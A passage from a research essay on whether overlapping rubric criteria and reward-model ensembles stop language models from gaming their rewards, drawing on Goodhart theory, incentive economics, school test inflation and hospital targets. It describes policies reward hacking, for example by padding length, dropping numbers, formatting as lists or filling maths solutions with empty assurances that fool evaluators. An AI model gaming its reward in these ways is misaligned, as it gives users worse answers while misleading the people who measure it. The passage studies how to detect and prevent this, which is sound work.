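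Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a single measure for simplicity and say in a footnote that several measures follow similar dynamics. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls regressional Goodhart the most benign kind, since the option with the highest score is still the best choice on average. The post also suggests optimising one measure and using a second, with independent errors, only to estimate how good the result really is. By that logic, a developer with two good dose criteria might train on one and keep the other for checking.

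The adversarial kind does not require a policy that intends to deceive. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which a regulator rewards an agent according to a measure and the agent finds an unforeseen way to raise it. They call these cobra effects, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A policy that training has pushed towards certain phrases fits this description. Deliberate manipulation by the policy would be a harder problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left it out because its models were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

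The damage errors do also depends on how large they can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If very large errors are extremely rare and the error is unrelated to quality, stronger optimisation keeps improving quality. If very large errors are common enough, a policy can obtain an enormous reward with no improvement at all. A rubric's reward cannot exceed 1, so this extreme outcome is impossible. But the finding that stronger optimisation keeps improving quality doesn't carry over to rubrics, because it assumes that quality has no upper limit and that errors are unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues think the second assumption fails in practice, and it clearly fails for a shortcut, which produces an error exactly where quality is missing.

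### Four conditions for overlap to help

Overlapping criteria should make gaming harder if their errors differ, the search is limited, hard requirements have at least as many copies as easy ones, and the rubric already covers most of what matters.

An overlapping criterion has a better chance of catching a vague reply if it requires different evidence, such as the dose per kilogram, than if it only rewords the original, because a judge may make the same errors on both wordings. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes instructions for writing paraphrased duplicates, under which any answer that passes the duplicate must also pass the original. If the judge marked such a pair perfectly consistently, the duplicate would offer no protection.

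If the search can continue indefinitely, independent copies only delay gaming. The simplest form of search is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that true reward follows this pattern for a broad class of methods that use an imperfect reward to choose among answers. Adding independent copies should move the peak to a larger N, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the decline.

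The copies also have to work on high-scoring replies. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that as optimisation gets stronger, errors among the highest-scoring answers dominate the outcome. In the paper's model, a reward that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly comes close to the ideal result under moderate optimisation, even if it gets the other 90% wrong. A dose criterion that rejects only obviously bad replies therefore adds little if the other criteria already reject them. A copy is valuable when a correct reply passes it and the best available shortcut fails it.

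The copies also have to be of the right requirements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a weighted sum favours easy marks. If the same amount of training could raise either the chance of good organisation by 20 percentage points or the chance of a correct dose by 5, the dose would need four times the weight to add as much to the expected reward. Using three copies of each criterion would not help, because it would triple both weights.

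A rubric's length can make its coverage look broader than it is. *ARCO* (2026), a method that generates criteria for the individual steps of an AI agent's work, produced three rubrics of seven criteria each. One contained the same sentence seven times, another had seven wordings of a single theme, and the third covered five themes. If the fever rubric has no criterion against false claims, adding one will help the parent more than adding a tenth check of the dose.

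## What happened when people were scored on many overlapping indicators?

Employers, lenders, schools and governments have long scored people on several measures at once. Economists have worked out when another measure is worth adding and how much weight it should get. Researchers in education and public administration have studied what teachers and hospital managers did once money or jobs depended on the scores.

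### When is another measure worth adding?

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considers an employer who can't see a worker's effort, only an outcome, such as the size of a harvest, that depends on both effort and luck. Paying for the outcome encourages effort but exposes the worker to bad luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay for that.

Now suppose the employer can observe a second signal. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, the signal can improve the contract exactly when it adds information about effort that the outcome does not already provide. It is worthless if

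p(y | x, a) = p(y | x)

where x is the outcome, y is the second signal and a is effort. In words, once the employer knows the outcome, the chance of seeing any particular signal no longer depends on effort.

Rainfall passes this test even though no worker controls it, because a poor harvest in a good year for rain suggests low effort. A second weighing of the same harvest fails the test if the scale is exact, but is useful if the scale makes random errors, because the second reading will have a different error. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) calls the principle the most robust result in its field, and extends it to cases where the worker might change effort by a lot rather than a little.

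The principle supports overlap, but the benefit is small when the measures share most of their errors. The basic model also assumes that the worker chooses only how hard to work, so it leaves out cheating. A farmhand who can press a thumb on the scale will do it at both weighings, so weighing twice doesn't solve the problem.

Most jobs also involve more than one task. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks. The standard treatment of such jobs is his 1991 paper with Paul Milgrom. In a simple version, pay is

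pay = fixed wage + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on two tasks and b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates. If an hour is equally tiring and equally productive on both tasks, the worker spends every hour on the task with the higher rate. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, b₂ is zero and any bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. An employer who needs both may then do best with a flat wage, provided the worker will do some work without a bonus.

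Paying a separate bonus on each of several measures of the first task double counts that task, as described earlier, and draws the worker's effort away from the second. The extra measures may still give the employer a more accurate picture of the first task.

### How much weight should a measure get if people can manipulate it?

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies scores that people can raise without improving the quality the score predicts. For example, a borrower can spread spending over several credit cards, which uses a smaller share of each card's limit but doesn't reduce the risk of default.

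In Ball's model, feature j has a true level ηⱼ, and the person can add a distortion dⱼ at a cost of dⱼ²/(2δⱼ). A larger δⱼ means that this person finds the feature easier to distort. The score is a weighted sum of the distorted features, with weights bⱼ. The person distorts each feature until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which gives

dⱼ = bⱼδⱼ

The distortion therefore adds bⱼ²δⱼ to the score. If everyone finds distortion equally easy, the lender can subtract the same amount from every score without losing information. Distortion does harm when some people find it easier than others, because the lender then cannot tell a reliable borrower from a skilled manipulator.

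Ball finds that the most accurate linear score usually gives some features less weight than is statistically justified given how people respond to the score. This discourages manipulation. It overweights other features so that the score stays right on average. When the features' errors are unrelated, the features rank from most underweighted to most overweighted in increasing order of σε³/σδ, where σε is the spread of a feature's errors and σδ is the spread in people's ability to distort it.

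The best weight on a correlated feature can be negative. In one of Ball's examples, two features both rise with quality, with covariances of 4 and 1, but their errors also rise together. Without manipulation, the best weights are 7/3 and −2/3. The weaker feature is useful mainly for subtracting the error it shares with the stronger one. A checklist that awards positive points for every overlapping item cannot subtract that error. If people can manipulate both features and the decision-maker sees them directly, the weights shrink to about 1.20 and −0.10.

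The formula for distortion also implies that spreading weight over several measures helps when a person has to distort each one separately. If n features of weight b/n, each as hard to distort as the original, replace one feature of weight b, the total gain from manipulation falls from b²δ to b²δ/n, so three features cut it to a third. But if a single trick raises all n features at once, the gain is still b²δ.

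Another possible defence is to keep people uncertain about the weights. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the employer does not. If the worker knows the weights, they put too much effort into the easier task. Uncertainty about which task will pay more leads a risk-averse worker to divide effort more evenly.

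Suppose a worker has ten hours and produces 1.2 units an hour on an easy task and 1 on a hard task. After the work is done, the employer tosses a coin to choose which task to pay for, at £1 per unit. Spending all ten hours on the easy task earns £12 or nothing, an average of £6. Splitting the time evenly earns £6 or £5, an average of £5.50. A worker who cares only about average pay will therefore spend all ten hours on the easy task. But if the worker's satisfaction equals the square root of pay, the easy task alone gives an average satisfaction of 1.73 and an even split gives 2.34, so the worker will prefer to split the time.

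However, uncertain weights expose the worker to more risk. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which the benefit is large enough to justify that risk. Their argument depends on risk aversion. Ball shows that a person who cares only about the average outcome responds only to the average weights, so random weights make the score noisier without deterring manipulation. Secrecy can also backfire if people guess differently about the weights, because their manipulation then varies more.

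### Kentucky's rising test scores

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test called KIRIS and promised teachers money for improved results. Scores rose quickly. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1998), a RAND report by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether pupils had learned that much more.

Studies of this kind check gains on one test against results on a second test of similar skills. In the United States, the second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that schools rarely prepare pupils for. If pupils have become better at maths, their scores should rise on both the state test and NAEP, but if they have mainly become better at the state test, their NAEP scores should rise much less.

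*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) lists Koretz and Barron's study among several that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP. An earlier review of the Kentucky test found that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to move an average pupil to roughly the 77th percentile, but did not rise at all on NAEP.

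In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues report that teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Some of the improvement was real, however. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998. The gain was in doubt for a time because the state had excluded some pupils from the 1998 test, but a further analysis found it statistically significant, as Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*.

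A gap between two tests also doesn't prove inflation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects to a similar comparison in Texas, arguing that scores should rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a general one. How strong this objection is depends on what people take the scores to mean. If a maths score is supposed to show only mastery of the state's curriculum, some of the gap is harmless, but if parents and employers read it as evidence of mathematical ability, a gain that disappears when the question looks different is misleading.

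### Why similar questions inflate together

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, trace score inflation to predictable patterns in tests. A test can sample only a small part of a subject. When little depends on the score, a sample is usually enough, because pupils who are good at one part of maths tend to be good at the others. High stakes weaken that relationship because teachers concentrate on the parts that appear in the test, and performance improves on those parts without improving on the rest.

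The correlations that justified the test can therefore stop holding once people start preparing for it. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) accepts the same argument, that evidence of a test's validity under low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using it to hold schools to account.

Koretz and Béguin describe two ways of preparing pupils that inflate scores without cheating. Reallocation means moving teaching time from topics the test leaves out to topics it covers. Pupils may really improve on the covered topics, but the total score no longer represents how well they know the whole subject. Coaching means teaching incidental details of the test questions, which makes scores misleading even for the topics the test covers.

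Questions about Pythagoras' theorem show how coaching can inflate scores. Test writers prefer triangles whose sides are whole numbers, and a preparation book for the Massachusetts state test advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Ten such questions would appear to test the skill thoroughly, but a pupil who had memorised the ratios could answer them all without knowing the theorem.

Marking schemes can have the same effect as questions. In a study of maths portfolios in Vermont that Koretz and Béguin cite, one teacher said: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

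Studies can partly show how similar two questions must be for preparation on one to help with the other. In a study of maths questions from the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate courses, close variants, which had the same content and style as another question, were generally easier than matched questions, which had the same content but a different style. Changing a question's style while keeping its content therefore tests something that restating it in the same style does not.

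Koretz and Barron tried a version of this in Kentucky, where the state reused some questions from earlier years. If teachers had coached pupils on the old questions, schools with the largest gains should have done unusually well on them compared with new questions. They found no such relationship in reading and a modest one in three of four comparisons in maths. Koretz and Béguin think the check probably missed much of the score inflation because the new questions resembled the old ones, so preparing for the old ones also helped with the new ones.

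### Audit questions

Comparing whole tests has practical drawbacks too. NAEP covers only a few grades and is not given every year, and pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose self-monitoring tests, which mix audit questions into the high-stakes test. An audit question covers something the score is supposed to represent but avoids the test's usual patterns. One on Pythagoras' theorem could allow a calculator and have an answer that is not a whole number, so that pupils could solve it with the theorem but not with the memorised ratios.

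Including audit questions in a test from its first year lets researchers compare their difficulty with that of ordinary questions before coaching begins. But the designers then have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers can get used to the audit questions too. Designers who wait a few years can study preparation books and target the tricks actually in use, but they can no longer compare the questions' difficulty before coaching. One solution is to give both kinds of question to pupils in another state where the test has no stakes, although that state has little reason to cooperate.

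Although making the whole test unpredictable would be simpler in principle, Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical because it would require a great many new questions and make scores hard to compare between years. They also point out that audit questions face a political obstacle, because everyone in the system benefits from rising scores and these questions can only leave the reported gains unchanged or reduce them.

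Koretz, Jennings and colleagues ran the first three trials in New York, where score inflation was already well documented. Average scores on the state's eighth-grade maths test had risen nearly seven times as much in its first three years as NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. The researchers added six audit questions to separate field tests in the first trial, and up to four to the real test in the second. In the third, they used questions on parts of the curriculum that the state had only just begun to test.

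An audit question may be harder than an ordinary one, so a lower score on it doesn't by itself prove inflation. The researchers therefore looked at which pupils had the largest gap between ordinary and audit questions. They expected larger gaps among pupils who had just missed the pass mark the year before, since schools have most to gain from coaching them. Many of the trials' separate tests showed this pattern, but a number found nothing. Most had few audit questions or few pupils, so a null result could mean either that the method had failed or that the test was too small to detect inflation. The trials support the idea of audit questions, but good ones are evidently difficult to write.

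### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005, the English health service gave each of its trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, an annual rating of zero to three stars. A few key targets, many about waiting times, strongly influenced the rating. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) argue that governing by targets assumes that a measured part can stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter.

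Both assumptions failed at Bristol Eye Hospital. A senior doctor told a House of Commons committee, which reported in 2003, that the hospital had met its waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. It was cancelling about 1,000 a month. The doctor linked the delays to at least 25 cases of lost vision over two years.

The targets also had benefits. Waiting times fell "sharply and steadily", according to the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who is quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research. In Bristol, new patients may well have been seeing a doctor sooner, so two or three more measures of their waiting times would have confirmed the hospital's success. A count of overdue follow-up appointments would have exposed the problem. Bristol's targets had a gap in coverage, unlike the Pythagoras test, which covered the right skill but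 checked it too predictably.

### How far the comparison with a trained model goes

In both education and health, an extra measure was useful when the existing way of raising scores did not also raise it. In the fever rubric, checking the dose against the baby's weight is like the calculator question, while rewording the dose criterion is like adding another 3:4:5 triangle. But people differ from policies in how they find and use shortcuts.

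A pupil may sit a state test once a year, and a school sees only a handful of results before it has to change its teaching. A policy makes far more attempts in a training run, so it can come across odd combinations of behaviours that no teacher would think of trying. A set of checks that withstood years of coaching might therefore fail within one training run.

People also have to put effort into manipulation, and in Ball's model a lower weight reduces manipulation because the reward justifies less effort. A policy has no such reason to hold back, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group can cancel out a low weight. If the replies in a group differ only in whether they use a shortcut, the update is equally strong whether the shortcut is worth 0.25 or 0.025. A low weight protects against the shortcut only if the replies also differ in other ways that affect the reward more.

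Uncertain weights are probably also much less effective here. Training responds to reward averaged over many replies, so the policy behaves more like the worker who cares only about average pay than the one who dislikes risk. The match is not exact because GRPO's rescaling changes how much each group of replies counts, so random weights could still have some effect.

The one advantage people usually have over a policy is that they know the scoring rule. Teachers can read marking schemes and past papers, and a single preparation book can spread a trick to thousands of classrooms. A policy normally has access to neither the rubric nor the separate marks, so it has to produce a shortcut by chance before training can reinforce it. Hiding the rubric offers only limited protection, though, because the policy gradually learns from the rewards which behaviours earn marks, and a capable model could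 guess many of the criteria from the prompt alone.

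## What happened when several reward models were combined?

Before rubrics became a common source of reward, researchers tried to prevent gaming by checking the same thing several times. They trained several reward models to predict the same human preferences and combined the scores into one reward. If the models make different mistakes, a bad reply that gets a high score from one model should get a low score from the others. Of the well-studied methods, these reward-model ensembles are the most similar to overlapping criteria.

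The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score instead. Another option is to subtract a penalty when the models disagree:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five reward models score three replies to the parent of the feverish baby, and λ is 0.5.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
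|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound reply | 0.7 from all five | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A shortcut that fools one model | 2.0 from one, 0.5 from four | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A shortcut that fools all five | 1.0 from all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first shortcut scores higher than the sound reply under the mean, but lower under the two stricter rules. None of the rules catches the second shortcut. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives cautious rewards from the single principle of treating the reward as a probability distribution and lowering it where the distribution is uncertain. But when five models make the same mistake, their agreement looks like certainty, so the reward isn't lowered.

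### Early success with simulated preferences

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to use ensembles against gaming in language models. It used the set-up of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which a large reward model replaces human raters. The large model chooses the better of two replies, smaller reward models are trained on those choices, and the large model's scores later serve as the reference for evaluating the trained policy. In this study the large model had 7 billion parameters and most of the smaller ones had 44 million. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the large model's choices flipped.

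Each ensemble had five models trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 replies per prompt, taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement between the models prevented over-optimisation entirely, so quality never fell as the search grew. Averaging the scores also prevented it when the labels were clean, but not when a quarter of them were wrong. The final scores were about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the reward scale puts zero, so the absence of a decline is better evidence than the size of the gain.

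Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is derived from. PPO is usually run with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Without this penalty, the two stricter rules reduced over-optimisation but did not end it. Adding the penalty with a weight of 0.01 ended it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which also limited the improvement.

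The models' disagreement during training helps to explain this. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean evidently moved towards replies that some models overrated. Adding a fourth model improved the results noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

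However, the set-up cannot reveal every kind of gaming, because the model that judged the policy had also supplied the preferences. If it favoured long replies, a policy that learned to write long replies would count as improved. The experiment therefore measures the errors that small reward models make in learning a set of preferences, but not faults in the preferences themselves.

### Exploits that the members share

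In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion using data from human annotators. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in random seed, which also changed the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained copy, like those of Coste and colleagues, with ensembles in which each member came from a different copy.

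The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest models that judged summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

This variety made the ensembles more useful. In best-of-N sampling on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five models with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and ensembles of five with different pretraining reached 90%. In reinforcement learning, the reference judge's score sometimes fell while the reward rose. This happened most with single models and least with differently pretrained ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest reward model size.

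The combining rule made less difference than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The minimum also requires the models to score on a common scale. Preference data fix only the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so one model might score everything three points lower than the others. The minimum would then always be that model's score, and the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that pulled the scores of each pair of replies towards zero.

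They also looked for changes in the policy's behaviour that the ensemble did nothing to stop, and found five.

| Task | What the policy did | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | Wrote its answers as lists | About half of answers, against 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Wrote longer summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copied more of the post | The longest sequence in common with the post doubled |
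| Factual summaries | Wrote shorter summaries | Length fell rapidly |
| Factual summaries | Left out numbers | The share of summaries with numbers fell rapidly |

These figures come from ensembles that averaged the scores of differently pretrained reward models. Three of the five members had the same effect on lists when used alone, so a stricter rule than averaging might have helped a little there. The factual summaries became shorter and lost numbers under every member.

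The lists are odd because they were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training then moves the policy into that region.

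A simpler explanation for the missing numbers is that a summary without figures can't contain a wrong one, so the models that checked factual consistency had no wrong figure to penalize. Similarly, a reply to the parent that never mentions a dose contains no dosing error. Adding more models that check for errors would not catch the omission, but a criterion requiring a dose would fail the reply.

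Later work suggests that different seeds are a fairly weak source of variety. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with eight parallel sub-networks in each expanded layer, then merged them into a single ordinary model. In PPO training with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions generally earned higher scores from the reference judge than four-seed ensembles did, whichever of three combining rules the ensembles used. The scores still declined after their peak. The reference judge had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it could have missed errors that they shared. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this problem when a judge without access to the preference data found more gaming than one trained on it.

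### Correlated rewards for different qualities

Rubrics also combine criteria for different qualities, which may still correlate. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a small case of this by training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two automatic rewards. One was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply. The other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They judged quality by an average of several other measures of wording and variety.

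Training on either reward alone first raised quality and then lowered it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward value at the turning point the proxy point. But improving a policy's score on one reward also tends to change its score on the other, so the researchers fitted a surface to the results that gave quality as a function of both rewards. Quality on this surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the proxy points they had found separately.

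They then used the joint values as targets. Their best method raises a reward's weight while the policy is below the target and lowers it when the policy overshoots, making it negative if necessary. The joint targets produced better replies than the separate ones, and targets 10% higher or lower did worse.

This suggests that how far to push one criterion in a rubric depends on which others rise with it. If two criteria both reward detail about warning signs, for instance, the reply may become too long sooner than it would under either criterion alone. The evidence for the size of the effect is weak. The experiment used one pair of rewards and did not vary how strongly they correlated, and the researchers deliberately chose a quality measure that falls when either reward goes too high.

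### Evaluators from different developers

Models that differ only in their seeds still share an architecture and training sources. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, combined evaluators with much less in common. They trained a small policy model, Qwen3-4B, to solve school maths problems from GSM8K without an answer key. They gave an evaluator each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

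At first the policy served as its own evaluator, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the answer key. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions contained many empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators with fixed weights: Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Mistral-Nemo from Mistral and Nvidia. They used the average of the four log-probabilities as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned to produce empty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

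Averaging logarithms is stricter than averaging probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.29, whereas the ordinary average is 0.68. The collapse happened even though one confident "No" greatly reduced the reward. But the evaluators were small, one of them was the policy itself, and all four answered the same question. SmolLM3 had also eventually misled the policy when it was the only evaluator. Stronger models answering different questions might have stayed reliable for longer.

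### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what an ensemble can learn from its own scores. In a simple version of their model, each evaluator's error is the sum of a part c that all of them share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent, the earlier formula for averaging correlated checks takes a simpler form for J evaluators, and their disagreement has a formula of its own:

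variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared part, which no number of evaluators can average out, does not appear in the disagreement at all. Compare two ensembles of five evaluators, each with a total error variance of 1 per evaluator:

| Shared part | Own part | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
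| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The members of the second ensemble disagree a quarter as much, but their mean has more than twice the error variance. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the worse ensemble.

Scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose all five evaluators give replies with headings an extra half point. The headings might make the replies half a point better, or the evaluators might all overrate them by that amount. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

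In another run, Rentschler and Roberts showed the policy's evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This helped far more than adding three evaluators, but it requires some problems with known answers. A stronger judge is a less certain substitute for those answers, because random errors in its scores look exactly like an error that the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two sources whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

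### A guarantee for unbiased ensembles

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives the clearest statement of what a larger ensemble can achieve. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty:

probability of a reply ∝ its probability under the starting model × exp(reward/β)

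where β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential makes errors expensive. If the reward overrates a reply by 0.5 and β is 0.5, the reply becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to a correctly rated one. If β is 0.1, it becomes 148 times as likely.

The reward is now the mean of n reward models. According to the theorem, as n grows, the true quality of the resulting policy approaches what it would be if the policy had trained on the average of all the reward models that the training procedure could produce. The expected gap shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound on the gap. If that average equals the true reward, the policy approaches the ideal one, but if the average is biased, the policy approaches the one that is best for the biased reward.

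The proof makes several assumptions:

- The reward models are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Their scores and the true reward are bounded.
- The policy is the exact optimum for its reward and KL penalty.
- For convergence to the ideal policy, the reward models must also be right on average for every reply.

Five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model can meet the first assumption, but their average keeps every bias from that model and from the preference data. Averaging reward models that were pretrained separately covers more possible models, which fits the advantage Eisenstein and colleagues found, but it still leaves any bias from the data they share.

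The assumption of an exact optimum is also hard to meet. In the paper's experiments, best-of-N sampling came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles.

The rate also leaves out a constant that can be enormous. For rewards between −1 and 1, its worst-case value is exp(2/β)/β, which is about 7 when β is 1 and nearly five billion when β is 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees little about a small ensemble under strong optimisation, even if the ensemble is unbiased.

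### From reward models to criteria

Errors shared by a rubric's criteria should survive averaging for the same reason that shared errors do in an ensemble. A rubric is usually less varied in one respect, because a single judge marks all the criteria, often in one reading of the reply. Even the least varied ensembles of Coste and colleagues had five separately trained models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a closer match to a rubric, with three small scoring layers on top of one shared model. In PPO training, this reduced the late fall in quality that a single reward model caused. That is mildly encouraging for criteria that share a judge, but the experiment measured quality with a larger reward model, so it may have missed some shared errors.

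Reward models and rubric judges also make errors for different reasons. Much of the benefit that Coste and colleagues found came from averaging out errors that small reward models had learned from wrong labels. A rubric judge is usually a general language model that never trained on those labels. Its mistakes may be more systematic, like the crediting of half-met criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. If so, averaging would remove fewer of them.

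Criteria, on the other hand, can each test something different. The members of an ensemble all predict the same overall preference, so none of them specifically checks whether a list suits the question or whether a summary has kept the important figures. A rubric can include both checks. This variety comes from the wording of the criteria and doesn't require a second model, though the judge still has to apply each criterion correctly.

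The rules for combining reward models apply only partly to checklist criteria. A yes-or-no mark has a fixed maximum, so if one of five equally weighted criteria is wrongly marked as met, it can add at most a fifth of the reward. This is less than the score of 2.0 added to the mean in the first example, so taking the mean is somewhat safer for criteria than for reward models. Taking the minimum gives credit only when the reply meets every criterion. The hardest criterion then has the most influence, much as the lowest-scoring model does in an ensemble with mismatched scales.

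A penalty for disagreement needs more care. If a reply meets a share p of equally weighted criteria, the variance of the marks is p(1 − p). With λ set to 1, the reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The penalty would lower the score of a reply that meets three of the four fever criteria from 0.75 to 0.56. In an ensemble, disagreement is a sign of error because all the members estimate the same quantity. But checklist criteria can measure different things, so a judge can be correct to pass a reply on its dose and fail it on its organisation. The penalty makes more sense within a group of near-duplicate criteria, where split marks usually mean the judge has misread the reply on at least one of them.

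## Do overlapping criteria share the errors of their judge?

Overlapping criteria protect against gaming only if their errors differ. That may be hard when one judge marks them all, and even different judges may make the same mistakes.

### One impression behind many marks

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences every specific rating. A judge model could show the same effect, for example by giving credit for a vaguely stated dose because the rest of the reply is warm and well organised.

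Halo is hard to measure because work that is good in one way is often good in others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate halo from these real similarities in quality, and fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored five competencies in a single response.

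A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The model estimates an essay's quality from all the judges' scores, so a judge that overrates one essay will score it above the prediction on several competencies at once. Sunkavalli therefore subtracted the predictions from the scores and measured halo as the average correlation between the remainders for different competencies. Halo averaged 0.26 across judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

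The planned comparison with trained human raters suggested slightly more halo in the models. But the humans had marked English essays on different qualities, so Sunkavalli had 11 of the models mark two sets of those essays on the qualities the humans had used. The models' median halo was 0.19 on one set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo than the higher of the two human figures on either set.

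Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, because the same human scores had shown a halo of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included no machine scores. One likely reason for the difference is that the 11 models dominate the joint estimate of each essay's quality. When a human disagrees with them about an essay, all of that human's scores deviate from the estimate together, which looks like halo. The study gives no good evidence that models have more halo than people, but it does show that the models' marks on different criteria are related in ways that the essay's quality doesn't explain.

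The problem may be larger for chatbot answers. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) report correlations above 0.93 for most criteria when popular judges scored Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of difficult requests to chatbots. Those correlations don't measure halo alone, because some answers must be good or bad on most criteria.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once?

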